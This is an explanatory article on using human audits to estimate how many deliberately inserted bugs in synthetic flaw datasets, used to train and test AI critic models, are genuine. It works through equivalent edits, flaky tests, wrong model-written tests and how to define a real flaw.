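# Using human audits to estimate how many synthetic flaws are genuine

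## What the audit measures and why it is needed

A synthetic flaw dataset is a collection of work samples, most often code, into which people or AI models have deliberately inserted flaws, with a record of each flaw. Researchers use these datasets to train and test critics, which are models that point out flaws in a piece of work. The datasets are appealing because whoever inserts a flaw should know what it is and where it is, so the records can serve as an answer key. But some inserted flaws are harmless, and some records describe the wrong problem. In a human audit, experts review a sample to estimate how common these cases are.

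Take a function that counts how many exam scores reach a pass mark:

```python
def count_passing(scores, pass_mark):
    return sum(1 for s in scores if s >= pass_mark)
```

Tampering means editing a piece of work to insert a flaw. Here it takes one character:

```python
def count_passing(scores, pass_mark):
    return sum(1 for s in scores if s > pass_mark)
```

Alongside the edit, the dataset stores a reference description, a statement of what the flaw is and where: "The comparison in the return line is strict, so a score exactly equal to the pass mark is not counted." And there is a test that exposes it:

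```python
assert count_passing([40, 50, 60], 50) == 2
```

The original function returns 2 and passes the test. The tampered one returns 1 and fails, and a typical pipeline would keep the item on that evidence alone. This is an example of automatic verification, which is any check that decides without a human whether an inserted flaw stays in the dataset. For work that can't be run, such as a research paper, a model's verdict usually replaces the test.

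The test gives the right answer in this example, but it could easily admit a bad item. Suppose the stored description were "the function crashes when the list of scores is empty". The test would still fail and the item would enter the dataset, but a critic that correctly pointed to the comparison would get no credit. Or suppose the exam rules required a score above the pass mark. The tampered version would then be correct, and the test would be based on a misreading of the rules. If a model's verdict replaces the test, even an equivalent edit, which leaves the code's behaviour unchanged, can enter the dataset.

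An inserted flaw is genuine if it meets the audit's written definition of a real defect and matches its reference description. The residual noise rate is the share of automatically verified flaws that fail this standard.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when training teaches a model to bluff, used the same method on a larger scale. The researchers took 974 short Python exercises with known solutions and made copies of the solutions that differed in one place (a swapped comparison, a constant off by one, or a dropped condition). They kept a copy only if it failed at least one hidden test and the original passed them all. That left 7,358 programs, which they call "real bugs". The label is probably right nearly every time, because the edits are small and the original solutions are trusted, but the tests are the only evidence for it.

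### How CriticGPT's contractors tampered with code

An influential earlier dataset relied on people to insert the flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI collected the data for CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. OpenAI took questions and model-written answers from its own training pipeline, selected answers that were at least half Python by line count, and paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into the code. After inserting each bug, the contractor explained the problem as if they had caught it in code review, and this explanation became the reference description.

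McAleese and colleagues also told the contractors to check that a critic model missed each new bug in at least one of three samples. They did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. They updated the critic twice along the way, so it was ChatGPT for some bugs and an early CriticGPT for others.

The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the tampered code: three from models and a "gold critique" that the researchers assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. OpenAI's short public account, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), explains that the contractor did the ranking because a person who has just inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique caught it. Raters agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a reference bug to go by, and critics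 trained without any tampered code did much worse. A false reference description would therefore have distorted the rankings.

A second, more experienced reviewer checked a random sample of tasks, with a median of 14% per contractor. McAleese and colleagues give that figure for the critique-comparison tasks and describe no separate re-check of the inserted bugs. They also trained classifiers to distinguish tampered code from untouched code. Small models struggled to do this, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace. But this isn't evidence that the edits broke anything, because an edit that broke nothing would pass this check most easily.

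McAleese and colleagues report no estimate of the share of inserted bugs that were genuine. That share may well have been high, because a paid programmer chose each bug, explained it, and then spent time judging critiques of it. But contractors tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, so the person who inserted a bug is not a neutral judge of it. Asking for bugs that critics miss also favours both subtle bugs and non-bugs, because a critic will reliably miss a bug that does not exist. OpenAI did not release the dataset, so outsiders cannot check with their own audit.

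### When a model does the tampering

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to do the tampering as a natural next step, hoping to get bugs closer to those that AI assistants produce by themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since done this in *SWE-at-Scale*. They collected 13,407 historical bug fixes from 688 code repositories and trained a model to turn each fixed file back into the broken one. They then ran the model on new code and kept a change if it made at least one previously passing test fail. A language model wrote the description of each bug from the code change and the failing test. People checked some of the output. Reviewers screened out trivial edits, and three engineers judged whether the bugs resembled those they would expect to meet in practice. The engineers' comparison did not measure whether the descriptions were true.

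In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned a model to insert bugs. They drew ten samples for each of 3,438 programs and removed duplicates, versions that were unparsable or heavily rewritten, and those that still passed every test, which left 12,629 samples. As evidence of quality, they report that small models trained on these samples got better at fixing bugs elsewhere. They report no human audit of the bugs. The improvement is encouraging, but the dataset could still contain a fair amount of noise, because a model can learn from data in which most, but not all, of the items are sound.

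Using a model instead of a contractor to insert bugs removes a safeguard. A contractor who inserts a bug and explains it has at least looked at the code and believes it is broken, but a model's record comes with no such human judgment. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models reviewing one another's work, had a model plant 150 errors in 30 documents and record the location, severity and correct answer for each as it was inserted. The researchers state that they ran no independent annotation study, so their results depend on the model having inserted the errors its records describe.

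Synthetic flaws are also often too numerous to check one by one. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) inserted 50,137 bugs across 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human labour. Those hours went into installing the software and parsing test output, and a bug was kept if it broke a test. CriticGPT's contractors typically needed about fifty minutes to write one critique. At that rate, reading all of these bugs would take roughly 42,000 hours. Confirming a flaw that already has a description should be faster, but even at five minutes each, the work would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two working years. Most teams can realistically check only a sample.

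Audits have found a non-negligible amount of noise. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) had models insert methodological flaws into experiment proposals reconstructed from published machine learning papers. Each proposal had to pass a series of automatic gates. Using reviewers with graduate training in the field, they then estimated that 86% of the 1,858 items were valid (95% confidence interval: 81% to 91%), which leaves a residual noise rate of about 14%. *Tampered ML* justifies the human audit on the grounds that "automatic gates do not replace expert judgment".

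*X-Coder* (2026) reports a comparable number for a related problem, synthetic programming tasks that come with model-written solutions and tests. Its researchers checked 150 automatically verified tasks by hand and found that 12.7% of the chosen solutions were wrong. The same share of tasks had wrong expected outputs, and 94% of those came from a single mechanical fault, which the team could then filter out. Finding a fixable cause can make an audit worthwhile even without the percentage.

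*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much the noise matters for training. The researchers trained models to judge whether solutions are valid, with and without screening the alleged errors in the training data. Screening raised the share of invalid solutions that the models rejected by 4.8, 2.3 and 0.6 percentage points on three test sets, with wrongful rejections of valid solutions capped at 5%. The smallest gain is within the spread between runs. The errors also came from solutions that were already wrong, not from tampering, so the experiment bears on synthetic flaw datasets only by analogy. Still, it suggests that knowing a piece of work contains some flaw is a poor substitute for knowing that a particular alleged flaw is genuine.

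### The residual noise rate, defined

To estimate a share, the people running the audit have to fix what they are counting, and there are three things to pin down.

The audit's population is every flaw left in the dataset after the last filter has run. An estimate from an earlier version of the pipeline does not carry over to the version that people download. For example, the 12.7% rate in *X-Coder* describes the tasks before the team added its new filter, and the rate among the tasks that survived the filter is presumably lower.

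Each unit in the audit is one flaw together with its reference description. A program with two inserted bugs contributes two units, and the 30 documents, each with five planted errors, contribute 150. Counting whole programs would hide cases where one bug is genuine and the other is not.

The verdict is genuine or not genuine. Reviewers often want a middle option, and Ebadian and colleagues offered one by using the labels valid, ambiguous and invalid. They counted only the valid items as good to get their 86%, and grouped the ambiguous items with the invalid ones. Counting ambiguous items as good would have given a higher figure from the same reviews, so the people running an audit have to decide how to count them before it starts.

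With these choices made, the definition is short. If the filters leave N flaws and B of them are not genuine, the residual noise rate is

r = B / N

Finding B, the number of flaws in the dataset that are not genuine, would require reading every item. The audit instead estimates r, the proportion that are not genuine, from a random sample of n flaws. If auditors find that b of these are not genuine, the simplest estimate of r is b / n. For example, if they reject 24 of 300 sampled flaws in a dataset of 12,000, the estimate is 8%, or about 960 bad items in the dataset. This assumes that every flaw had the same chance of selection and that the auditors made no mistakes. Real audits often need to correct for unequal selection and auditor error.

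Two other percentages are easy to confuse with this one. The discard rate is the share of candidate flaws that the filters throw away. The miss rate is the share of inserted flaws that a critic fails to point out, or 100% minus the catch rate. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset by having GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors into machine learning papers, and all three percentages are available for it.

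| Quantity | What it divides | Value in Xi and colleagues' dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Discard rate | Candidates removed ÷ all candidates | 95% for GPT 5's errors, 68% for Gemini's |
| Residual noise rate | Retained flaws that are not genuine ÷ all retained flaws | About 3% for GPT 5's errors (2 of 59 reviewed), about 10% for Gemini's (6 of 59) |
| Miss rate | Flaws the critic fails to point out ÷ all flaws shown to it | 61% for the best critic, over 713 flaws |

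The discard rate is a poor guide to the noise rate. The filters removed a far larger share of GPT 5's errors than of the other model's, yet reviewers found fewer bad ones among those that remained, though with 59 reviewed from each model, that difference could be chance. Most of the discarded errors were removed because they were too easy to spot. The filter for invalid errors removed only about 1% of the candidates from either model. A test-based filter can also discard genuine flaws, because a bug in code that no test exercises will not make any test fail. So when a pipeline rejects half its candidates, as Yang and colleagues' did, the rejected flaws may or may not be the invalid ones.

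Real misses are harder to separate from noise, because a critic that correctly says nothing about a harmless edit is scored as having missed a flaw. A few bad items can raise the miss rate far out of proportion to their number. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found that six of 120 hardware modules that had failed their tests were equivalent to the correct versions, and that these six accounted for half of the reviewing models' recorded misses.

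### The steps of an audit

The work runs in this order:

1. Write down what counts as a genuine flaw, including what to do with borderline cases and with real flaws whose descriptions are wrong.
2. Freeze the dataset after its last filter and list every flaw with its reference description.
3. Divide the list into strata if some kinds of item are likely to be noisier than others. A stratum is a group, such as the items of one difficulty, that the audit samples separately.
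4. Choose the sample size from the precision that the decision at hand requires, and draw the items at random.
5. Give each auditor the original work, the tampered version and the description, along with a way to run the code where there is code to run. Have more than one auditor judge at least some of the items independently.
6. Estimate how often the auditors themselves go wrong, both by false rejection (calling a genuine flaw not genuine) and by false acceptance (the reverse), and correct the raw share accordingly.
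7. Combine the strata in proportion to their size in the full dataset, and report the residual noise rate with an interval around it.
8. Use the result to repair the filters, remove bad items or adjust the critics' scores. If the filters or the inserting model change, draw a new sample.

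## How false flaws pass automatic checks

People usually conclude more from an automatic check than it shows. A test that passes on the original code and fails on the tampered code shows only that the two runs ended differently. The flaw is genuine only if the edit caused the difference, the test expects the right answer, the reference description matches the edit, and the original code was sound. Any of these conditions can fail even when the check passes. A check that never runs the code requires even more assumptions.

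### Edits that change nothing

This function returns the largest of three whole numbers:

```python
def largest(a, b, c):
    if a >= b and a >= c:
        return a
    if b >= c:
        return b
    return c
```

Changing the first `>=` to `>` is an equivalent edit, though it looks like a boundary error. If `a` and `b` tie for the largest, the edited function moves on to the next condition and returns `b`, which is the same number. A description such as "returns the wrong value when the first two numbers are equal" would therefore be false. *Cerebro* (Garg, Ojdanic and colleagues, 2021) works through a similar function with 11 one-place edits, two of which are equivalent.

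A reliable test cannot fail on an equivalent edit, so pipelines that require a failing test mostly keep these edits out. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), for instance, keeps an injected bug only if the unit tests fail on it. Equivalent edits get through when the check is a compiler or a model's judgment. For example, an edit to an experiment proposal might raise every method's training time from 100 to 120 epochs, and a model might accept a description saying that the comparison is now unfair.

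It would be convenient to have a program that detects every equivalent edit, but no such program can exist. Suppose one did. Take any program and any input for it, and write two functions that differ in a single constant:

```python
def original():
    run(program, data)
    return 0

def edited():
    run(program, data)
    return 1
```

If the program stops on that input, the two functions return different values. If it runs forever, neither function returns anything, so the edit makes no difference. The detector could therefore determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in all cases, and computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

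This rules out only a detector that is right about every pair of programs, and many individual edits are easy to classify. In practice, it matters more that proving equivalence takes different evidence from disproving it. A single input on which the versions behave differently proves that an edit is not equivalent, but versions that agree on a million inputs could still differ on the next.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) edited code from pull requests and selected the edits that the project's own tests missed. The study then had a model write a test to tell each edited version from the original, and kept only the edits that some test could detect. This is stricter than asking a model for its opinion, but it also discards real bugs for which the model couldn't find a revealing test.

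### Meta's count of equivalent mutants

In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) counted how often a language model's edits were equivalent to the original code. They had Llama 3.1 70B write privacy bugs into Kotlin classes from Meta's apps. They kept the edited classes, or mutants, that still compiled and passed the existing tests, because they wanted to write new tests for bugs that the existing ones missed.

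They then examined 381 of these mutants by hand, drawn from Messenger, WhatsApp, Instagram and the software for Meta's wearable devices. Of these, 137 (36%) were equivalent to the original. In 93 of the 381 (24%), the model had only added a comment describing a bug, without changing the code that runs. One comment began "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated". The assessor had to think noticeably longer about equivalence for only 10 mutants (2.6%).

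The 36% was measured on candidates that had passed every existing test but that no check had yet confirmed as flaws, so it is not a residual noise rate. Selecting candidates that pass also raises the share of equivalent edits, because these always pass, while many real bugs fail and are dropped. On the other hand, Foster and colleagues counted a mutant as a real change if it altered the program's internal state, even if the output stayed the same. An audit that requires a visible effect might reject more mutants.

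Meta's pipeline also had an automatic detector for equivalent mutants, which used the same language model to judge whether both versions of the code would always do the same thing. Its precision, the share of mutants it labeled equivalent that were, was 0.79 when "unsure" counted as "equivalent". Its recall, the share of equivalent mutants it found, was only 0.47. Including mutants whose code was identical to the original, which a plain text comparison catches, raised precision to 0.90 and recall to 0.69. After the team also removed the added comments, precision reached 0.95 and recall 0.96.

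For someone building a flaw dataset, the detector's most important errors are the equivalent mutants it lets through as real changes. On the published counts, it initially let through 277 mutants, of which 72 (26%) were equivalent. Stripping comments reduced this to 8 of 259 (about 3%) without making the model better at judging code. Foster and colleagues attribute the high final scores to the mutants themselves, most of which were either obviously different or obviously equivalent. A dataset of subtler edits might benefit much less.

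Foster and colleagues put the usual rate of equivalent mutants from rule-based tools at 10% to 15%, and their own model had a higher rate. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats the proportion as negligible in practice and leaves equivalent mutants in. It seems risky to assume a low rate for a new generator without checking.

### Text that misleads a model judge

A model judging code also reads the words around it, so the comments in Meta's mutants are one case of a wider problem. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how such text affects models' judgements of programming-contest solutions. They used five languages, with 200 tasks per language and one correct and one incorrect solution per task. They added text that didn't change the program's behaviour and asked models whether each solution was correct.

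The most damaging addition was a comment that misdescribed the task. It cut the share of correct Java solutions that GPT-4o recognised as correct from 86.5% to 59.8%. This kind of error matters to dataset builders because the judge is calling correct code faulty. If a tampering model leaves the code unchanged but adds the comment "this loop skips the final record", a judge may well confirm a flaw that doesn't exist.

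Text can also hide real flaws. When Moon and colleagues inserted the words "correct code", GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect Java solutions fell from 63.3% to 51.0%. Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring did not remove the biases. These models are old, and current ones may be less easily swayed. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges in software engineering, points out that most of the evidence covers isolated biases on single tasks.

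Stripping comments is easy and helps, but a judge that checks a flaw against its reference description still reads a claim that the flaw exists. Moon and colleagues did not test this setup. It would be safer to have the judge compare the two versions before it sees the description, or to require a specific input on which they differ and then run both versions on it.

### Checks that never exercise the flaw

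Some pipelines confirm only that the tampered code compiles. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model insert further errors into contest programs that already contained human bugs. They instructed the models to inject exactly one new bug, avoid comments and formatting changes, and record the bug's type and position. Their validation script ran the C++ compiler in syntax-only mode, the Java compiler, and Python's equivalent syntax check, but it did not run the programs.

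The dataset relies on that check for all 8,808 programs with injected errors. A compiler would accept the edit to `largest` above. Granger and colleagues say that the check does not guarantee that the injected errors are plausible or that the programs run, and that this may add noise to later evaluations. The dataset comes with test cases, so others could test the programs further.

Tests would settle only some cases, though, because 6,086 of the injected errors went into programs that already had a human bug. If such a program fails a test, the old bug may be the reason. To isolate the new error, someone would have to find an input on which the program behaves differently before and after the injection.

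A check can also look like a test without being one:

```python
def check():
    assert count_passing([40, 50, 60], 50) == 2
```

If a test puts its assertion inside a `check()` function and no other line calls `check()`, Python never evaluates the assertion, so every version of the function being tested passes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports this fault in a released dataset of paired correct and buggy programs. Many of the programs came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of short Python tasks. The released MBPP tests defined functions containing the assertions but never called those functions.

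*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a similar failure in a set of injected defects made for testing critics. Each defect was supposed to come with a witness, an input on which the edited program fails. The filter checked only that the witness field, which the injector had filled in, was not empty. It should have recovered the first failing input from the hidden tests. The filter executed none of the 281 recorded witnesses, of which 179 were strings and 102 were lists.

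Four of the five other filters also accepted cases that their written rules excluded. These included a test suite that reported success after exiting early and a process that stopped without any failed assertion or exception.

Most of the edits probably did break something, since over eight readings a critic flagged 90 of the 92 accepted programs and only 11 of their 92 unmodified originals. But using a critic's flags to validate a dataset meant to measure critics would be circular. Running the witnesses would have shown only that behaviour changed, not that the specification ruled out the new behaviour.

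### Tests that fail for another reason

Even a test that runs can fail for reasons unrelated to the edit. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or a network connection. By chance, it can pass on the original program and fail on a mutant (an edited version), and the mutant then counts as detected. *FlakiMe* (2019), a tool for studying flakiness under controlled conditions, models this effect.

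Small failure rates add up. Suppose a project has 200 tests, each of which fails at random once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails during a single run of the whole suite is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

A pipeline that ran the test suite once on each tampered version would therefore accept nearly one in five harmless edits as flaws. If it required the same test to fail three times in a row, it would reject almost all of them.

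In *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), Facebook's engineers put a logging statement inside each edit and ignored failures from tests that never reached it. This removes failures from unrelated parts of the system, but a flaky test that runs the edited line can still fail by chance and make a harmless edit look like a flaw.

Rerunning a test doesn't help when the environment causes the failure. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) identified 28 tests that failed because of a change in the operating system, browser or version of Node.js, the program that runs the JavaScript. If a pipeline tests the originals on one machine and the tampered copies on another, such a test could fail every time on the second machine, regardless of the edit.

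Hardware code has its own version of this problem, such as the simulator artifacts that Mahmud removed from RTLReviewBench. In *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, Zhu and Ranawat (2026) scored hardware code repairs both by simulation and by formal proof of equivalence. They traced almost all the disagreement between the two methods to how each treated resets and the first clock cycle.

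A false flaw can also pass because a different edit made a test fail. *BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o Mini to insert bugs into OpenTitan, an open-source hardware design. Its pipeline compiled each altered design and ran the project's existing regression tests, a much stronger check than the one in *Tricky²*. But each bug scenario contained two edits, and if the design compiled and at least one test failed, the pipeline marked both edits as successful, even if one of them was harmless.

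Jasper and colleagues report 94.2% "functional accuracy" for the pipeline. This is the share of scenarios that passed the checks within two retries, and it doesn't measure how many of the 1,000 individual edits in the final set were genuine. They also report that 104 edits compiled but went undetected, and they count these as bugs that the tests missed. Some may be, but an equivalent edit would also compile and go undetected, and they report no check for equivalence.

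A model asked for one bug may make several changes without reporting them all. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares ways of injecting faults into the cloud software OpenStack, warns that model-written changes can alter behaviour in several ways at once or replace too much of the original code. A test may then fail because of a side effect that the bug's description doesn't mention.

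The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* has a good way to catch harmless edits in bugs made of several edits. It requires the tests to keep failing after every partial fix. If one of two edits were harmless, undoing the other would make the tests pass, and the benchmark would discard the bug.

### Generated tests that are wrong

A model may write the test as well as the flaw, and it can get the expected answer wrong:

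```python
assert count_passing([50, 62, 71, 49, 50], 50) == 3
```

Four of these scores reach the pass mark, so the correct function fails this test. A pipeline that ran the test only on the tampered copy would accept any harmless edit as a bug. Running the test on the original too exposes the mistake, if the pipeline has a reliable original. Even then, a test can check for something the original happens to do but the task never required, such as the exact wording of an error message.

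When a model writes both the solutions and the tests, there is no trusted original. For *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025), human experts examined 300 Python samples from such a pipeline. The model-written tests had labelled 200 of the solutions correct and 100 incorrect. Junior experts assessed the tests and wrote more, aimed at edge cases and error handling. Two senior experts then reviewed the juniors' tests and corrected or extended them.

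Of the solutions that failed the model-written tests, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. Gureja and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.07 between the model-written and expert tests, compared with 0.77 between the junior and senior experts' tests.

No one had deliberately tampered with these solutions, so 49% is not the noise rate of a flaw dataset. The junior experts' tests could also have missed real bugs. Still, a project that collected "flawed" programs this way would have reason to doubt roughly half of them.

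The main problem with the tests was incompleteness, not wrong expected answers. The experts judged 53.6% of the tests correct but incomplete, and only 21% correct and complete. Even among samples whose tests they had verified as correct, kappa was only 0.09. A correct test shouldn't fail a correct solution, so this disagreement presumably comes from faulty solutions that pass incomplete tests. A pipeline that tampers with such solutions starts from code that is already broken.

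Dong found that generating more tests and taking a vote did not filter out wrong tests well. Dong counted a test as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution failed it, and checked whether a test's verdict on a program held up when the model generated further tests. Among the failures that a majority of the new tests confirmed, 12.2% still came from wrong tests, compared with a limit of 2% set in advance. This is probably because a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it the same way again.

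### Real flaws with wrong descriptions

The tampered `count_passing` uses a strict comparison, so it returns 1 instead of 2 for `[40, 50, 60]`. Suppose a model sees only this output and writes, "The function ignores the last score in the list." Ignoring the last score would also give 1, so the description fits the failed test even though it is false.

A second input, `[40, 60]`, distinguishes between the two explanations. The tampered function correctly returns 1, but a function that ignored the last score would return 0.

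*BugPilot* (2025) generates its descriptions in roughly this way, with a model writing a bug report from the output of the failed tests. In one of its methods, the bugs are also unintentional, because they occur when a coding agent tries to add a feature and breaks something. These bugs are probably more realistic, but there is no intended flaw to describe, and the faulty line may be inside a large change.

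*StaAgent* (2025), which creates buggy programs to test code-analysis tools, also runs a test and has a model judge whether the failure message and the program's behaviour fit the intended bug. This should catch a bug that is described as a crash but actually produces a wrong count. It might not catch the example above, in which the false description fits the program's actual output.

*GUITAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that test graphical interfaces, requires the model that injects a defect to also state the correct behaviour, the symptom a user would see, and a short script of clicks and typing that reproduces it. The researchers verify these claims in a separate step. Such specific claims are also easier for an auditor to check.

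Locations are simpler, since a program can compare the two versions and list the lines that changed. But a large change may contain only one faulty line.

### Originals that were already faulty

Tampering produces a flaw only if the original was sound in that respect. If the original was already faulty there, the edit may change nothing important or may even repair something. A faulty original also distorts a critic's score, because a critic that reports the old defect appears to have raised a false alarm.

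In Dong's study of scientific results, each of 74 "clean" items contained a program, its inputs, a log, a results file and a short report. Before any critic saw them, all 74 had passed deterministic checks and reproduced their reported values when rerun. A critic still flagged 12 of them, and 8 of those flags were correct.

Most of the confirmed defects concerned one sentence of the report, which said the program had run on the inputs in a particular file. In nine items, the inputs were instead inside the function call, and the critic flagged seven of these. It also flagged two items for a unit label that contradicted the code's documentation. These defects are fairly small but real, and the automatic checks could not detect them. An AI agent, not a human rater, decided which flags were right, so the figure of 8 is itself a model's judgment.

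Widely used benchmarks have the same problem. Dong excluded two tasks because their reference solutions failed their own tests. Farrag ran the paired programs against the strongest public tests available, then examined programs that passed but that reviewing models still rejected. Counterexamples exposed defects in 79 of them. In a separate case, the reference solution behind the stronger tests had the same defect as the program under test, so both produced the same wrong answer.

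An auditor therefore needs to compare the original with the task, ideally before looking at the edit. The table lists what to give the auditor for each type of false flaw.

| Type of false flaw | Check that lets it through | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Edit that changes nothing | Compiler or model's verdict | An input on which the two versions behave differently; for a paper or proposal, the conclusion that no longer holds |
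| Comment or other text that announces a flaw | Model's verdict | A comparison of the two versions with comments removed |
| Flaw that no check exercised | Compiler, uncalled assertions or an unexecuted witness | A log of the test or witness running on both versions |
| Test failure with another cause | A single failing test run | Repeated runs of both versions in the same environment, with each edit also tested alone |
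| Wrong test | Model-written test | The task statement, and an expected answer worked out without the test |
| Real flaw with a wrong description or location | Any failing test | The list of changed lines, and an input that separates the described flaw from other explanations |
| Original that was already faulty | Incomplete tests, or tests that share the original's mistake | The task statement and the original, to review before seeing the edit |

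## Defining a genuine flaw when experts disagree

Two careful auditors can reach different verdicts on the same evidence because people disagree about what counts as a flaw. One might say a slower algorithm isn't a flaw because its output is still right, while the other says it is because users would notice the delay. The noise rate would then depend on who reviewed which item. To prevent this, the people running the audit need to write down what counts as a genuine flaw before anyone reads the sample.

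A result from Dong suggests how much the wording can matter. Dong had 110 model-written programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones, and critics from three model families missed 57 of them in all 20 readings. AI raters then sorted those 57 by cause in two separate rounds. In the first round, the raters first asked whether the visible tests covered the input that made the program fail, and decided that they did not in 46 cases. In the second round, they first asked whether the specification settled the right answer, and decided that it did not in 44 cases. They attributed only 2 to gaps in the visible tests. The definitions and the raters also changed between rounds, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

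Writing the definition first also stops a team from adjusting it until the noise rate looks good. The first draft will have gaps, so it helps to try it on about 20 items from outside the sample, revise the wording, and then make no further changes.

### Four questions instead of one verdict

An auditor who has to answer "is this a real flaw?" must weigh several things at once, and a bare "no" doesn't reveal which of them failed. It is better to ask four separate questions:

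1. Behaviour: does the tampered version behave differently from the original on some input that the task doesn't rule out?
2. Requirement: does the difference break a requirement that the task states and the original meets?
3. Consequence: would the difference matter to someone using the code?
4. Description: does the reference description correctly say what is wrong and where?

The auditor answers each question with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". A flaw is genuine if all four answers are "yes", not genuine if any answer is "no", and ambiguous otherwise. A short script can work out the verdict from the answers, so the team can later apply a different definition without rereading the items.

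Auditors should support their answers with evidence. For a "yes" on behaviour, they record an input and the two outputs. For a "yes" on the requirement, they copy the sentence that the tampered version violates. The strict comparison in `count_passing` easily meets the criteria. The failing test supplies the input and the two outputs, and the task asks for scores that reach the pass mark. A student who scored exactly the pass mark would wrongly fail, and the description names the comparison.

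The three questions need different wording for experiment proposals. The behaviour question becomes whether the original and changed proposals would lead a researcher to run different experiments. The requirement question becomes whether the changed experiment could still support the claim it is meant to test. The consequence question becomes whether the change could plausibly alter the conclusion. These questions require more judgment than those for code, because a proposal states an aim but has no specification to quote.

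### Three borderline cases

This function checks a list of identification numbers for duplicates:

```python
def has_duplicate(ids):
    seen = set()
    for i in ids:
        if i in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(i)
    return False
```

Suppose the tampering replaces the set with a list. The function still returns the right answer, but Python now searches `seen` one entry at a time. For 100,000 different numbers, that takes about five billion comparisons instead of 100,000 quick lookups.

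The definition has to specify whether running time is part of behaviour. It seems sensible to include it and use the requirement question to decide the case. If the task sets a time limit that only the original meets, the flaw is genuine. If the task doesn't mention speed, the answer to the requirement question is "no".

Even an explicit time limit may not settle whether a slow but accepted solution is faulty, because that depends on what the problem setter intended. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new tests for programming-contest problems to find faulty solutions that the official tests had accepted. They left timeouts out of all their bug counts because they had no way to recover the problem setters' intent.

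The next function handles an input that its task never mentions:

```python
def average(scores):
    if not scores:
        return 0
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The only instruction is to "return the average of the scores". If the tampering deletes the check for an empty list, the function crashes when given one. Many programmers would call that a bug, but others would say that an empty list has no average, so crashing is better than returning a misleading zero.

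Contest problems usually avoid this dispute by listing the inputs they allow. Xie and colleagues accepted a failure as evidence only if the input was within the problem's stated limits, and they dropped 1,094 submissions that had failed only on forbidden inputs. Everyday specifications rarely state which inputs are allowed. A workable rule is to answer "no" on the requirement when the task doesn't mention it, with a note giving the reason, and to keep "can't tell" for tasks that are unclear or contradictory.

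The last case is a change that never reaches the output:

```python
def number_passing(scores, pass_mark):
    passed = sorted(s for s in scores if s >= pass_mark)
    return len(passed)
```

If the tampering sorts the list in descending order, `passed` has different contents but the same length. Software testers would call this a real change under weak mutation testing, because it alters the program's internal state just after the edited code runs. Under strong mutation testing, they would call it an equivalent edit, because the difference must also reach the output and this one doesn't.

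Foster and colleagues used the weak standard for their count at Meta. It suited tests of small units of code and took less work than the strong standard, which would have required them to check by hand whether later code masked the change on every path to an output. They describe this check as highly labour-intensive.

An audit should still use the strong standard, because a difference that nobody can observe can't matter to a user. "Output" should include anything that outlasts the call, such as a file, a database record or a stored value that later code reads. If the program saved `passed` for a ranking page, the reversed order would count. Some items will take too long to trace, so the definition could set a limit of, say, 15 minutes. An auditor who hasn't found an observable difference or ruled one out by then would answer "can't tell".

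| Case | Behaviour | Requirement | Consequence | Description | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower duplicate check; the task sets a limit that only the original meets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it mentions speed | Genuine |
| Slower duplicate check; the task doesn't mention speed | Yes | No (silent) | Yes, for long lists | Yes, if it mentions speed | Not genuine |
| Crash on an empty list; the task doesn't mention empty lists | Yes | No (silent) | Yes, if empty lists occur | Yes, if it mentions the crash | Not genuine |
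| Reversed internal list | No | No | No | No, if it claims a wrong count | Not genuine |

### Where experts part

Reviewers for Ebadian and colleagues judged 210 tampered experiment proposals and called 166 valid, 27 ambiguous and 17 invalid. For most of the 44 they did not call valid, they agreed that the tampering had changed the method but doubted that it had made the experiment clearly worse. They saw the change as a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a problem whose seriousness depended on details missing from the proposal.

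Four reasons recur in the written comments, and the four questions would have distinguished them. A defensible alternative fails the question about the requirement, a change too small to matter fails the one about consequence, and a flaw whose stated mechanism is wrong fails the one about the description. In a case of the last kind, one reviewer wrote, "I doubt that the mentioned effect is real". The fourth reason was missing context, which calls for the answer "can't tell".

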